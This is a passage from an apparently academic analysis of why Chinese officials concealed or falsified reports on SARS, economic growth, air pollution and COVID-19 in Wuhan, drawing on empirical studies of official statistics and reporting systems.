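The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and according to Huang, these hospitals withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. Jiang found 146 SARS patients in just three of them, more than ten times the number the minister had announced for the whole city.

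The city's official count later rose by 302, from 37 to 339. If the earlier count included none of Jiang's 146 patients and the later one included them all, those three hospitals account for nearly half of the increase. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and may use different definitions of a case. But it suggests that much of the undercount in the epidemic's most notorious false figure could have arisen without the city government lying.

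The army's separate reporting line was legal under the 1991 rules, which had its health department report to the ministry according to military regulations. Army hospitals did have to report civilian patients as other hospitals did, and one early SARS patient at the army's No. 301 Hospital was a civilian, a woman from Shanxi province who had been on a business trip. But the reporting deadlines applied only to listed classes of disease, and SARS was not yet listed. This gap in the law worsened the division between the army and the city.

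Huang relates these problems to "fragmented authoritarianism," a model of Chinese politics in which officials below the very top have to bargain because none can command the others. A senior health official admitted that the ministry had to negotiate with other departments before it could act. The national disease control center had to negotiate with local centers for virus samples. Career incentives do not explain delays in which officials wanted information but could not get it.

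Divided authority explains missing figures better than it explains deliberate silence. If Jiang's account is accurate, ministry officials were able to tell the heads of army hospitals in early March to keep quiet. But the army hospitals' silence also counts against the claim that officials hid SARS to protect local growth, since these hospitals were not responsible for a local economy.

### What doctors did not know

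Doctors in Guangdong were treating a disease with no known cause. On February 18, after examining just two samples, the national disease control center's chief virologist announced that the cause was chlamydia, a type of bacteria that antibiotics can treat. An official who believed the announcement had an honest reason to think the outbreak would soon be over.

Later data also partly support some of Guangdong's reassurances. Breiman and colleagues, who worked with the WHO team in China, report that new cases in the province peaked in mid-February and then declined every week through May. Guangdong's claim in March to have no new cases was false, but its outbreak was easing. Cases were also difficult to count, because only about half of the province's patients had known contact with another SARS patient and some may have had a different illness.

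Still, officials can publish how many people have a disease without knowing its cause. Secrecy also contributed to doctors' ignorance. The woman from Shanxi fell ill after visiting Guangzhou in February. Doctors in her home province did not recognize the disease, and neither did those at No. 301, who first put her in a ward with three other patients. She reportedly infected at least 12 people in two army hospitals. About a month earlier, Guangdong's health officials had a report that described the disease's symptoms and how to handle cases.

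### The leadership succession

Clark suggests that the once-in-a-generation coincidence of the outbreak with a change of national leadership may have caused more of the trouble than Chinese communism itself did. Hu Jintao became leader of the Party in the month the first patient fell ill, and president on March 15, the day WHO issued a worldwide alert about SARS. The authorities barred Chinese media from reporting the alert. No provincial leader could have silenced the whole country's press, so the order probably came from the national leadership.

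Huang adds that power at the top was unusually dispersed. The Party had enlarged the Politburo Standing Committee, and the outgoing president, Jiang Zemin, still chaired the military commission. Because the leaders decided by consensus, having more people to consult slowed their decisions.

The leadership succession explains the nationwide silence in March much better than local officials' evaluation scores do. It does not explain why Guangdong told the public nothing in early January, when there is no sign that national leaders had heard of the disease. It also does not explain why the denials continued after March 18, when the new government was in place.

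Careers were at stake at the national level too. The same session of the Congress reappointed Zhang Wenkang as health minister, so if he had announced in early March that SARS had reached the capital, he would have done so just before his own job was confirmed. Nobody has shown that this influenced him. But his case illustrates how hard it is to separate the leaders' wish for silence from their subordinates' ambition, since officials can advance their careers by keeping quiet when their superiors want them to.

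### How the causes combine

These causes can strengthen one another. In the reporting decision model, an official hides the trouble if the expected loss from hiding it, g × q × D, is less than the loss from reporting it, R. Each rival explanation changes one of these terms. The table uses invented numbers and keeps the damage to the official's career from reporting at 2.

| Situation | R | g | q | D | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
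|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear duty to report, one chain of command | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Report |
| No legal duty, so a lighter penalty for silence | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.4 | Hide |
| Divided authority, so silence is harder to trace | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | Hide |
| The official expects the disease to fade | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | Hide |
| Secrecy law adds a risk of prosecution | 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Hide |

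The official starts out willing to report, and any one of the four changes is enough to reverse that. But if reporting did no damage to the official's career, R would fall by 2 and the official would report in every row. With no legal duty, for example, either restoring the duty or removing the damage to the official's career would produce an honest report. Either change would prevent all of the concealment, so it makes no sense to attribute 60 percent of it to careers and 40 percent to the law.

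The last row applies only to disclosure outside the government, because the secrecy law did not punish officials for informing their superiors. The succession is missing from the table because it could change several terms at once. Leaders who want silence make reporting riskier for officials and are less likely to punish them for keeping quiet.

China changed its disease law and built a new reporting system after 2003, which removed some of these causes. But *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) finds that local officials in Wuhan were still slow to share information about COVID-19. Yang (2026) points out that authority was still fragmented among localities and that reports still had to pass through many layers. The gap in the 1989 law may have made concealment easier in 2003, but officials could evidently delay sharing information without it.

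### Other governments during SARS

Huang concedes that officials anywhere would probably face a similar dilemma between protecting public health and protecting the economy and social stability. Governments with no cadre evaluation system have also hidden epidemics, which supports his point. According to *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'* (Fidler 2004), governments have often failed to report outbreaks even when international rules required them to, usually because they feared that other countries would restrict trade and travel. In 2003 the rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no international duty to report SARS.

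Hong Kong provides the closest comparison, since it belonged to China but had its own government, a free press and an elected opposition. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* (Koplan and McPheeters, 2004) describes it as more open than the mainland and reports that it identified and reported its early cases. But according to deLisle, its government said that SARS was being contained just before the disease swept through two buildings at the Amoy Gardens housing complex. The press and opposition politicians attacked the government's response, and the legislature voted on a motion calling for Hong Kong's leader to resign. Hong Kong's officials also wanted to reassure people, but critics could challenge them without waiting for an order from the Politburo.

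One-party rule does not always lead to concealment either. Clark credits Vietnam's Communist government with a swift and capable response, and calls authoritarian Singapore the star of the crisis. Unlike Guangdong, both countries got the virus from abroad. Officials who announce an imported disease can blame another country, so reporting it does them less harm.

Taiwan and Canada, both democracies, show how much depends on what a government can gain or lose from bad news. Taiwan asked WHO for help in early March. Beijing had long kept it out of the organization, and Taiwanese officials argued that this exclusion was causing deaths, so publicizing their cases had a political benefit. For Toronto's mayor, as is more usual, bad news was harmful. *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (deLisle 2004) describes the mayor railing at WHO over its warning against travel to the city,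 which was losing visitors and business. An elected official can resent bad news as much as an appointed one, but protesting publicly against a travel warning is very different from hiding patients.

### Records that could settle the question

Huang, Liu, Clark and deLisle all base their arguments on how events unfolded. None of them compares officials' evaluation targets or promotion prospects with what they reported about SARS, so their work cannot show how large the effect of career incentives was. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for other official figures, such as economic statistics.

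Some of the records needed to measure the underreporting of SARS existed in 2003. Breiman and colleagues saw detailed forms on individual patients, and Chinese officials told them that Guangdong had stored blood and respiratory samples from many of those patients. The forms and samples could establish roughly how many people were ill on each date. Comparing that number with the reports that hospitals, cities and the province sent upward would show where cases went unreported or were reported late.

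If careers were the main cause, delays should have been longer where a city's leader was in the running for promotion than where the leader was about to retire. The secrecy rules applied everywhere, so they would not produce that difference. But Guangdong had only six affected cities by February 12, too few for a convincing statistical test. If divided authority was the main cause, most of the unreported cases should have been in army hospitals or other places outside the local government's control. The evaluation contracts for 2002 would show whether any of the city leaders had a target for disease control.

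Minutes and internal reports would therefore be important evidence, especially those showing what Beijing's city government told the Party Center in March. Huang's claim that the city deceived the country's leaders is right if it sent them the low public figures while its own hospitals were reporting many more cases, and wrong if it sent them much higher figures than it published. Even if the documents proved him right, they might not show whether city officials were protecting their careers or giving the leadership the quiet month it wanted.

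## Statistical evidence that officials falsify the figures they are judged by

Economists and political scientists have tested whether Chinese officials' career prospects affect the figures they report on economic growth, accidental deaths and air pollution. They have studied growth the most. It is easy to falsify because a county's leaders control the staff and budget of the statistics bureau that calculates its GDP. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) lists several ways to inflate GDP. Leaders can tell the bureau to make up a number, press firms to overstate their income, or count the output of a local firm's branches elsewhere. Firms can also pay extra "tax" that the county later returns.

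Some officials have confessed to falsifying figures. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, admitted that the province had inflated its revenue and GDP figures by at least 20 percent between 2011 and 2014. But a few confessions cannot show how common falsification is, or whether officials do it to help their careers.

### Growth and electricity

To answer those questions, researchers usually compare two measures of the same thing, one that affects officials' careers and one that is harder to fake or attracts less attention. They check whether the gap between the two widens when officials have more to gain from a good result. A gap alone proves little, because two measures of an economy never agree exactly.

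According to an American diplomatic cable from March 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and judged Liaoning's economy by its electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) subtracts annual growth in electricity use from annual GDP growth for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. The result was about one percentage point higher in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor than in other years. In quarterly data, which used electricity production instead, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points higher.

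The evidence is fairly weak. In most of the annual models, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce one this large up to a tenth of the time. The result could also arise if leaders stimulated real activity that uses little electricity, such as services. It held when Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and growth in construction, but he accepts that a real business cycle could explain some or all of it.

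Zeng and Zhou (2023), in *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China*, raise two more objections. Subtracting one growth rate from the other assumes that an extra point of electricity growth always goes with an extra point of GDP growth. Almost every leader also wants promotion every year, so a turnover year does not clearly separate those with a strong motive from those without one.

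### Mayors aged 57 and 58

Zeng and Zhou used the Party's age limits to make a sharper comparison. Mayors can be promoted to a vice-provincial post at 57 but not at 58, and mayors of the two ages are otherwise much alike. If the hope of promotion makes mayors work harder, both reported growth and real economic activity should be higher in cities with mayors just under the limit. If it makes them falsify figures, only reported growth should be higher.

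The study covers the careers of 892 mayors in 277 cities from 2003 to 2013. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which fits a line to the results on each side of a cutoff and measures the jump between the two lines. It checks reported growth against electricity use, other measures, and each city's brightness at night, which satellites record and a mayor can hardly fake. The table gives the extra growth in cities whose mayors were still eligible for promotion, based on mayors aged 55 to 60.

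| Measure | Years | Extra growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported GDP | 2003–2013 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Night lights | 2003–2013 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Electricity use | 2003–2013 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Reported GDP | 2014–2018 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Night lights | 2014–2018 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Suppose a city with a mayor of 58 reports growth of 9 percent. The first row implies that a similar city with a mayor of 57 would report about 12.4 percent, but its lights would brighten only half a percentage point faster, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Zeng and Zhou conclude that mayors close to the limit add between 2.5 and 3 percentage points to their city's reported growth rate, about a quarter of the average reported rate of 10.9 percent.

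The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is based on 295 yearly observations from 115 cities, and the range within two standard errors of it is about 0.5 to 6.3 points. When Zeng and Zhou included mayors from the age of 51, for a total of 1,105 observations, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Night lights might also miss real growth, so Zeng and Zhou tested them on a case in which growth did slow. In 2005 the government began grading city leaders on cutting sulfur dioxide in certain pollution control zones. GDP growth there fell by about 1.5 points and the growth of night lights by 1.2, so a real rise of three points should show up in night lights. Electricity is a weaker check than it looks, because its standard error is so large that the third row is compatible with a real rise of 3.4 points.

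The evidence also counts against two other explanations. City spending did not jump at the age limit, as would be expected if a last-minute building program had raised GDP before it added any light at night. Comparing the same mayor on both sides of the limit still gave an estimate of 3.3 points, so the result does not arise just because able mayors win promotion before they turn 58 and leave weaker ones behind.

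The extra growth appeared in manufacturing and services, at about four points each, and hardly at all in farming. False farm figures are riskier because the agriculture ministry estimates harvests by satellite. Farming is also too small a part of most cities' economies for its figures to be worth falsifying.

An inflated figure makes it harder for the next mayor to show growth, because it raises the starting point. New mayors reported growth about 1.3 points lower in their first year if their predecessor had left office close to the age limit, while the growth of night lights did not clearly change. They may have used their first year, which would count little toward promotion, to bring the figure closer to the truth. But when Zeng and Zhou allowed for lasting differences between cities, the effect shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

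In *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, Yi puts the last chance of promotion earlier than Zeng and Zhou do. Among 536 city Party secretaries and 583 mayors between 2010 and 2015, the last chance of a vice-provincial post with real authority came at 55 for secretaries and at 53 or 54 for mayors. Zeng and Zhou count a wider range of posts as promotions, which may explain the difference. Yi also found that reported GDP rose faster relative to electricity use under secretaries aged 55, a sign of inflated growth figures.

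Their superiors seem to have expected this exaggeration. A secretary of 55 needed about 1.45 points more growth than secretaries of other ages to win promotion. This is the discounting of subordinates' reports that Downs described. It also penalizes secretaries of 55 who report the true figure, which gives them a new reason to exaggerate.

### The change in evaluation after 2013

Xi Jinping became the Party's leader in November 2012. According to Thornton's review of Wallace's later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, Xi warned in Hunan in 2013 that the Party should not treat officials as heroes for GDP growth alone. The Party's 2014 rules for selecting cadres gave less weight to GDP and more to environmental protection, political loyalty and government debt.

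After the change, mayors under the age limit no longer reported faster growth than those over it (fourth row of the table). From 2014 to 2018, mayors aged 57 still had a 53 percent chance of promotion, compared with 11 percent for those aged 58. Mayors therefore still had a last chance at promotion before reaching the limit, but a high growth figure now helped them less. Zeng and Zhou infer that officials stop inflating a figure once it stops counting toward promotion.

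That is the most natural reading, but the later estimate is imprecise. Assuming the two periods are independent, the difference between 3.4 and −0.8 is a little less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. Xi also began a sweeping anti-corruption campaign at about the same time, so mayors may have become more honest because they feared investigators, even if growth still mattered to their careers.

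### Targets that officials really meet

Officials can also respond to a target by actually meeting it. In *Growth at the Margin*, Chen (2025) collected almost two decades of growth targets for more than 300 cities. These targets were demanding because each level of government tended to set a higher target than the level above it. Provincial targets were often 10 to 30 percent higher than the national one, and city targets were typically another two or three percentage points higher.

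Chen estimates that 56 to 103 percent more cities finished just above their growth target than would have if results were spread smoothly. Economists call this bunching. It can result from real growth as well as fraud, because officials in a city heading for growth of 9.8 percent against a target of 10 can persuade factories to produce more before the year ends.

Chen looked for signs of this in more than 300,000 yearly records from manufacturing firms. In cities that just met their target, firms added about 6 percent more to their inventories than in cities that just missed it, and their sales were about 4 percent higher. Their energy use and pollution were also higher. Firms would have little reason to exaggerate their pollution to help a mayor, so this is good evidence that the factories really were producing more. Chen judges that more than 80 percent of the jump in firms' output was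 real.

Chen does not claim to have shown that the targets caused the extra production. Some of that production may also have been wasteful, since goods that go into a warehouse count toward GDP even if nobody wants them. Still, the study seriously challenges the idea that officials under pressure mostly make up numbers.

Both results may be right. A city that is a fraction of a point short can close the gap with some overtime, but producing three extra points of growth is much harder than making them up. The firms Chen studied were also all manufacturers, while Zeng and Zhou found just as much unexplained growth in services. In either case, bunching shows only that officials cared about the target, and researchers need a second measure to learn how they met it.

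### Inspectors and informal contacts

Nian studied an attempt to stop the falsification. In 2005 the National Bureau of Statistics placed survey teams in about 40 percent of counties to collect data on prices, incomes and harvests. The bureau appointed and paid the teams, so they did not depend on county leaders. In May 2009 the bureau also told them to check local statistics, and the government introduced penalties, up to dismissal, for leaders who falsified figures or failed to notice serious distortion by others.

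Nian compared 1,779 counties with and without teams from 2005 to 2018. After the reform, reported growth in counties with teams fell by 0.58 points relative to the others, controlling for changes in night lights. That was about 5 percent of the average reported rate. The counties with teams were larger, which might have biased the comparison. But most of the teams had grown out of earlier ones that the bureau assigned to counties at random in 1984, and an analysis based on that random assignment gave similar results.

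The teams of independent staff arrived in these counties in 2005 but made no visible difference for four years. Growth figures became more accurate only when the staff could report leaders for punishment. The new penalties (D in the reporting decision model) applied in every county, so the difference between counties probably came from the greater chance of getting caught (q) where the teams worked.

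The reform reduced falsification less among leaders with stronger career ambitions, who had more to gain from false figures, and in places with weaker institutions, where leaders may have interfered with the teams. Nian measured how much falsification fell relative to other counties, so the result does not show how much remained.

Superiors may also learn the truth through people they know. In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) used machine learning to predict a plausible growth rate for each Chinese city and treated any excess in the official figure as falsification. The excess was smaller in cities where higher-level leaders had strong informal networks. They argue that these contacts give leaders a second source of information, as Mao's security guards did during the famine. But the method can mistake a poor prediction for falsification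 when a city is unusual, and because leaders do not acquire their networks at random, something other than the networks may explain the smaller excess.

### Deaths and births

Accidental deaths are a closer comparison to an epidemic than economic growth is, because officials play them down rather than exaggerate them. In 2004 the central government began setting each province yearly ceilings on deaths from various kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found that the distribution of reported deaths dropped sharply at the ceiling.

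They take this as a sign of manipulation, and they are probably right, because nobody can control the exact number of fatal accidents in a year. But a province close to its ceiling might also stay under it by shutting its most dangerous mines for a few weeks. Without an independent count of the dead, the pattern cannot show how many deaths officials left out.

Officials faced a veto target for births. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) found that mayors who reported better enforcement of the One Child Policy were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of performance that mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. They argue that the government meant to promote capable officials but underestimated how hard it was to verify their results. If so, superiors were partly selecting mayors for their ability to manipulate the results they reported.

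### Blue-sky days

Air pollution provides the best evidence, because researchers could see what happened when local officials lost control of the figures. From 2006 to 2010 part of a city's environmental grade depended on its number of "blue-sky days," when an index of air pollution was below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula. If p is the percentage of days in the year that were blue-sky days, the score for air quality was

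20 × (p − 30) ÷ 55,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 20. A city with 80 percent blue-sky days therefore scored 18.2, and it needed about 18 more such days for full marks. A day with an index of 101 counted no better than one of 300. The easiest way to gain points was to lower the readings that only just missed.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollution readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. If cities reported honestly, the number of readings should change smoothly across the cutoff for a blue-sky day. In about half the cities it changed abruptly for PM10, the dust and soot particles up to 10 micrometers across that usually determined the index. A city could get more blue-sky days honestly by closing factories or banning cars, but it could not control pollution precisely enough to cause such a sharp break. Readings for sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom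 determined whether a day counted, showed no such break.

The suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind, when a false figure would have been harder to notice. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent record of the air in each city. Their test would miss a city that lowered all its readings by the same proportion.

Comparisons with independent records can also mislead. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a study of five large cities where readings from local monitors differed significantly from those at American embassies and consulates. But Wallace notes that Beijing's official figures covered particles of a different size from the embassy's, and that the government had moved its monitoring sites toward cleaner suburbs. Moving monitors to cleaner areas improves the average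 without falsifying any readings, much like Shanghai's alleged use of its own standard for diagnosing SARS.

### What automatic monitors revealed

Until 2012, city environmental bureaus collected air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Over the next two years, the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent their readings to Beijing in real time and published them every hour. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same.

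In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose at once by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch, but satellite measurements of haze did not change. Reported levels stayed higher over the following year, so the jump was not a brief fault in the new system.

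Among the other pollutants, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent and sulfur dioxide did not change significantly, so officials had mostly falsified the pollutant that affected their evaluation. Of the 74 cities with complete enough records to test separately, 33 showed a clear jump in that pollutant, and in 12 the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and more polluted ones had underreported more. Cities where more officials had been convicted of corruption had not clearly underreported more, which suggests that falsifying a target and taking bribes are different problems.

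The deadlines for the switch fell on January 1, in the season when Chinese air is dirtiest, so Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the season and the weather. The flat satellite readings also make it unlikely that winter smog explains the jump. Some cities chose to switch early, but the jump was even larger in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline and so did not choose their own date.

The false figures probably affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled after the switch to more accurate readings and stayed higher. News coverage of pollution increased at the same time, so the new readings may account for only part of the increase in searches.

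Automatic monitoring did not end the cheating. According to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air-quality detectors, partly by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. This is much riskier than writing down a lower number, because someone has to go to the station, the tampering leaves physical evidence, and a system that compares neighboring stations may flag unusually low pollution readings.

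### Complaints that went no further

These studies all concern numbers, but officials also decide which events to report. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) gained access to internal messages between an agency that monitored citizens' complaints and the officials above it. Citizens had posted the complaints publicly online, so Pan and Chen could compare them with what the agency reported to its superiors.

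Stanford News (2018) reports that city officials were less likely to pass on accusations of misconduct against themselves, such as embezzlement, graft and violence, than complaints about pollution or education policy. Pan and Chen considered more innocent explanations, including that officials had dismissed some accusations as hearsay or too minor to report. The study covers only one channel for complaints, so it cannot show how common such omissions are elsewhere. But it directly documents distortion in what officials report to their superiors, rather than inferring it from satellite images or electricity bills.

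### A disease with no target

None of these studies uses reports of infectious disease. Researchers could apply the same method by comparing reported cases with a less closely watched figure, such as sales of fever medicine, in the weeks around a people's congress. The main difficulty would be the season, because the national session comes in March, soon after the New Year holiday and the worst of the winter flu, both of which affect how many people see a doctor.

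Most of the findings apply poorly to the first weeks of a new disease. In December 2002 no official had a target for SARS, so there was no ceiling or score that gave officials a reason to lower the count. The pollution studies suggest that officials mostly leave figures alone when they have no target for them. On that evidence, one would expect local officials to report a strange pneumonia to their superiors, as those in Heyuan did.

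The career explanation for Guangdong's silence also requires that officials hide one kind of trouble to protect their score on something else, such as growth or public order. None of the studies of falsified numbers tests this. Pan and Chen come closer, because the officials they studied withheld complaints that no target measured, but those complaints were accusations against the officials themselves. Complaints about pollution, which might embarrass a city without accusing anyone of a crime, were more likely to reach their superiors. An outbreak that nobody has yet mishandled is more like the pollution, but it becomes more like the accusations once officials have delayed and can be blamed for it.

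The studies apply much better to the period after April 2003, when superiors threatened to sack officials over a single case. That threat made the case count a veto target with a ceiling of zero. The evidence on accidental deaths and blue-sky days makes it more likely that some of the later fall in reported SARS cases was false, though it cannot show how much.

These remedies also work better for a known disease than for a new one. The survey teams and the air monitors checked quantities that someone had already decided to measure. Inspectors could have audited Guangdong's hospitals after February 3, when the province issued a standard definition of a case, but in December they would not have known what to count. Reporting cases by computer can stop city officials from lowering the figures before they reach Beijing, but a doctor still has to recognize the disease and enter the case.

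## Reporting reforms, the failure in Wuhan and the new laws, 2004 to 2026

On January 1, 2004, less than nine months after the leadership ordered officials to stop hiding SARS, China launched an online system that sends reports of infectious disease cases directly from hospitals to a national database. The government built it to prevent local officials from hiding another outbreak. Sixteen years later, hospitals in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, did not use it to report their first COVID-19 patients. The government has since rewritten its disease laws and begun to reward people who are first to report outbreaks, but local leaders still have a large say in the careers of those who must report them.

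### How a case reaches the national database

Lv and colleagues describe how a case is reported. A doctor who finds a notifiable disease tells a designated hospital office, usually called the public health department. Only its staff can log in to the system, and they enter the case. The system automatically alerts the disease control center in the hospital's district or county and stores the record in the national database. The national disease control center, its local branches, the national health ministry (now the National Health Commission) and local health departments can all view it there.

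Direct reporting was meant to bypass the levels of government that could each hold back a case under the old monthly reports. Only the hospital's own hand-off remains, so in the earlier example the share of bad news reaching the center would rise from 41 percent to 80 percent. Delays are also easier to trace, because officials in Beijing can see the date of a late entry. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, calls the system a technocratic solution to weaknesses in governance, since it sped up reporting without changing who had power over the people entering the data.

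The network connected 98 percent of hospitals at county level and above and 88 percent of township hospitals, according to Tong, Hansen and colleagues (2015) in *Infectious Diseases, Urbanization and Climate Change*. But more than 70 percent of health care visits took place in village clinics, where staff might not recognize a rare disease. Some hospital doctors also failed to report cases, despite random checks by inspectors, because they gained nothing tangible by reporting and saw treating patients as their job.

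Tong and colleagues also mention that disease reporting had become an important indicator in the evaluation of local governments, whereas the township contracts of the 1990s had apparently ignored disease. They do not give the indicator's weight, so it may have counted for little compared with growth and public order. It was also better suited to familiar diseases, because an inspector can compare a hospital's measles records with its measles reports but cannot do the same for a disease that has no name yet.

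The system also had a legal weakness. The national disease control center ran it but had no authority over hospitals or even its own local branches, so it could not make anyone use the system. Lv and colleagues found that the law set penalties for officials who concealed or delayed a report, but the rules on the online system set none for reporting by other means. Under technical standards issued in 2015, hospitals were to enter unknown infectious diseases within two hours, but the standards were not legally binding. The health ministry's reporting rules of November 2003 had left local health departments to supervise reporting in their own areas. A hospital that telephoned the local disease control center could argue that it had done its duty.

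Yang recounts that in the spring of 2019 Gao Fu, the head of the national disease control center, told a reporter he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, because the surveillance system was so good. That July, the National Health Commission held an exercise in which officials practiced reporting an imported coronavirus. Hubei rehearsed for a similar disease before Wuhan hosted the Military World Games that year.

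### Who was in charge of an emergency

While disease reporting became more centralized, the Emergency Response Law of 2007 shifted control of most emergencies to local governments. It did so because the health ministry had struggled during SARS to manage a crisis that involved many other parts of the government, whereas a mayor can give orders to the police and the schools as well as the hospitals.

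The law sorts public health emergencies into four levels, from Level I ("especially serious") down to Level IV ("ordinary"). The State Council runs the response to a Level I emergency. Lv and colleagues explain that at the lower levels, the local government directs disease surveillance, decides when to warn the public and coordinates the response. Local health departments and disease control centers must obey it. The National Health Commission can send advice and experts but cannot make the decisions.

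The local government also determines the level of the emergency, so city and provincial leaders who wanted to stay in charge could classify an outbreak as below "especially serious." The direct reporting system was supposed to guard against this, because officials in Beijing would see the cases accumulate and step in. But the people entering the cases worked in hospitals and health departments that took orders from the local government. The 2007 law gave local governments more authority over them, which made the 2004 system a weaker safeguard.

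### How Wuhan bypassed the system

The first reports in Wuhan were prompt. On December 26, 2019, Zhang Jixian, the head of respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital, noticed four unusual cases of pneumonia and told the city's disease control center the next day, according to *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* (Shangguan, Wang and Sun, 2020). Over the next two days the hospital saw three more patients, all from the Huanan seafood market.

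Hospitals reported cases of unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centers by telephone and left them out of the online system. On December 30 the city's health commission sent an urgent notice telling every hospital and clinic in Wuhan to look for such cases from the past week and email it the results by four o'clock that afternoon. City officials evidently wanted a quick count, but the results went to the city, and the national database still contained no cases.

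Gao Fu learned of the outbreak that same day from social media. Yang compares the direct reporting system to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

This first detour caused a delay of only a few days. Gao knew of the outbreak four days after Zhang Jixian noticed the patients, and between January 1 and January 3 several national laboratories were working to identify the virus. The national authorities soon knew that an outbreak existed, as they had with Guangdong in 2003, but they had much more trouble finding out how fast it was growing.

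In early January 2020, a hospital could enter a confirmed case in the direct reporting system only after the Wuhan health commission, and then the Hubei health commission, had approved it. The approvals restored two of the steps that the system had removed. If the hospital and the two commissions each passed on 80 percent of bad news, 51 percent would reach the database, compared with 80 percent if the hospital reported directly. The real share was probably much lower. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital later said that an instruction to report cautiously had turned into "trying not to report at all."

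Wuhan's health commission also narrowed the definition of a case. Lv and colleagues report that it changed the diagnostic protocol issued by experts from the National Health Commission so that only people exposed to the Huanan market counted. The change excluded anyone who had caught the virus from a relative or a patient, without any doctor having to hide a record.

The Wuhan health commission reported no new confirmed cases from January 5 to January 17. But Shangguan and colleagues list four new cases for January 16 and seventeen for January 17, most likely because they date cases by when they occurred and the city announced them a day or two later. They also give the city's totals of 59 patients with unexplained pneumonia on January 5 and 41 people infected with the new coronavirus on January 11. The number fell because the second count included only patients in whom doctors had confirmed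 the virus.

One group of modelers estimated that Wuhan had 1,723 infected patients by January 12. The estimate was meant to include everyone who was ill, and many of those people had probably never seen a doctor or had seen one who mistook the illness for flu, so the gap between it and the official count of 41 does not measure how many cases officials hid. But with about 1,700 people ill, the city would be very unlikely to go almost two weeks without a new confirmed case unless officials were keeping cases out of the count.

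### Meetings, banquets and motives

Wuhan's health commission gave no updates on the disease from January 6 to January 10, while the city's people's congress and its advisory body held their main meetings of the year. The provincial meetings followed in Wuhan from January 11 to January 17. The commission resumed daily updates, each reporting no new cases.

On January 15 Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, reportedly suggested limiting travel out of Wuhan and restricting mass gatherings. The city's tourism office went ahead with its Spring Festival promotions, including free tickets to local attractions. Hubei's Party secretary and governor attended a holiday gala. On January 18 more than 40,000 families took part in a banquet at Baibuting, a housing community that had won a national award as a model neighborhood.

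Lv and colleagues blame the cadre evaluation system for the failure in Wuhan. Local leaders would be judged on stability and growth after the emergency, so they protected the meetings, the model neighborhood and the holiday trade. This explanation fits the timing in Wuhan better than in Guangdong, where the silence began weeks before any congress. It would also explain why local officials ignored the advice of Ma, a national minister who had no control over their careers.

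The link between promotion incentives and officials' conduct in Wuhan remains an inference. Lv and colleagues quote no Wuhan official about promotion and cite no evaluation contract. Party officials traditionally avoid bad news during political meetings, whether or not they hope to be promoted. The leaders who attended a gala may also have thought it was safe.

Lv and colleagues also consider whether local officials were covering up a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They find this unlikely because the institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the central government, so the city had neither the authority nor much reason to protect it. The city also closed the market on January 1 and built its case definition around it, which is consistent with officials believing the market was the source. This evidence concerns what local officials believed and has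 little bearing on where the virus came from.

### What officials got wrong

Yang puts more weight on error. When officials met in Wuhan on New Year's Eve, they had a good deal of clinical, epidemiological and genetic evidence, and the authorities had several genetic sequences of the virus from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing. The officials decided to close the market and start an emergency program. In Yang's account, officials and experts relied too heavily on the idea that people were catching the virus from animals at the market and took too little account of the possibility that they were catching it from one another.

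The case definition made this mistake hard to correct. It allowed only patients with a link to the market to be confirmed, so to a sincere official reading the city's figures in mid-January, they would have seemed to prove that the market was the source. Evidence of spread between people would have come from patients without such a link, whom the definition excluded.

Officials who believed that the market was the source could expect the outbreak to end once it was closed. In the reporting decision model, that belief lowers g, the chance that the trouble will grow, so even an official who would lose very little by reporting might keep quiet. Incentives and misjudgment therefore worked together in Wuhan, because officials had reasons to want the outbreak to be small and wrongly inferred from their figures that it was.

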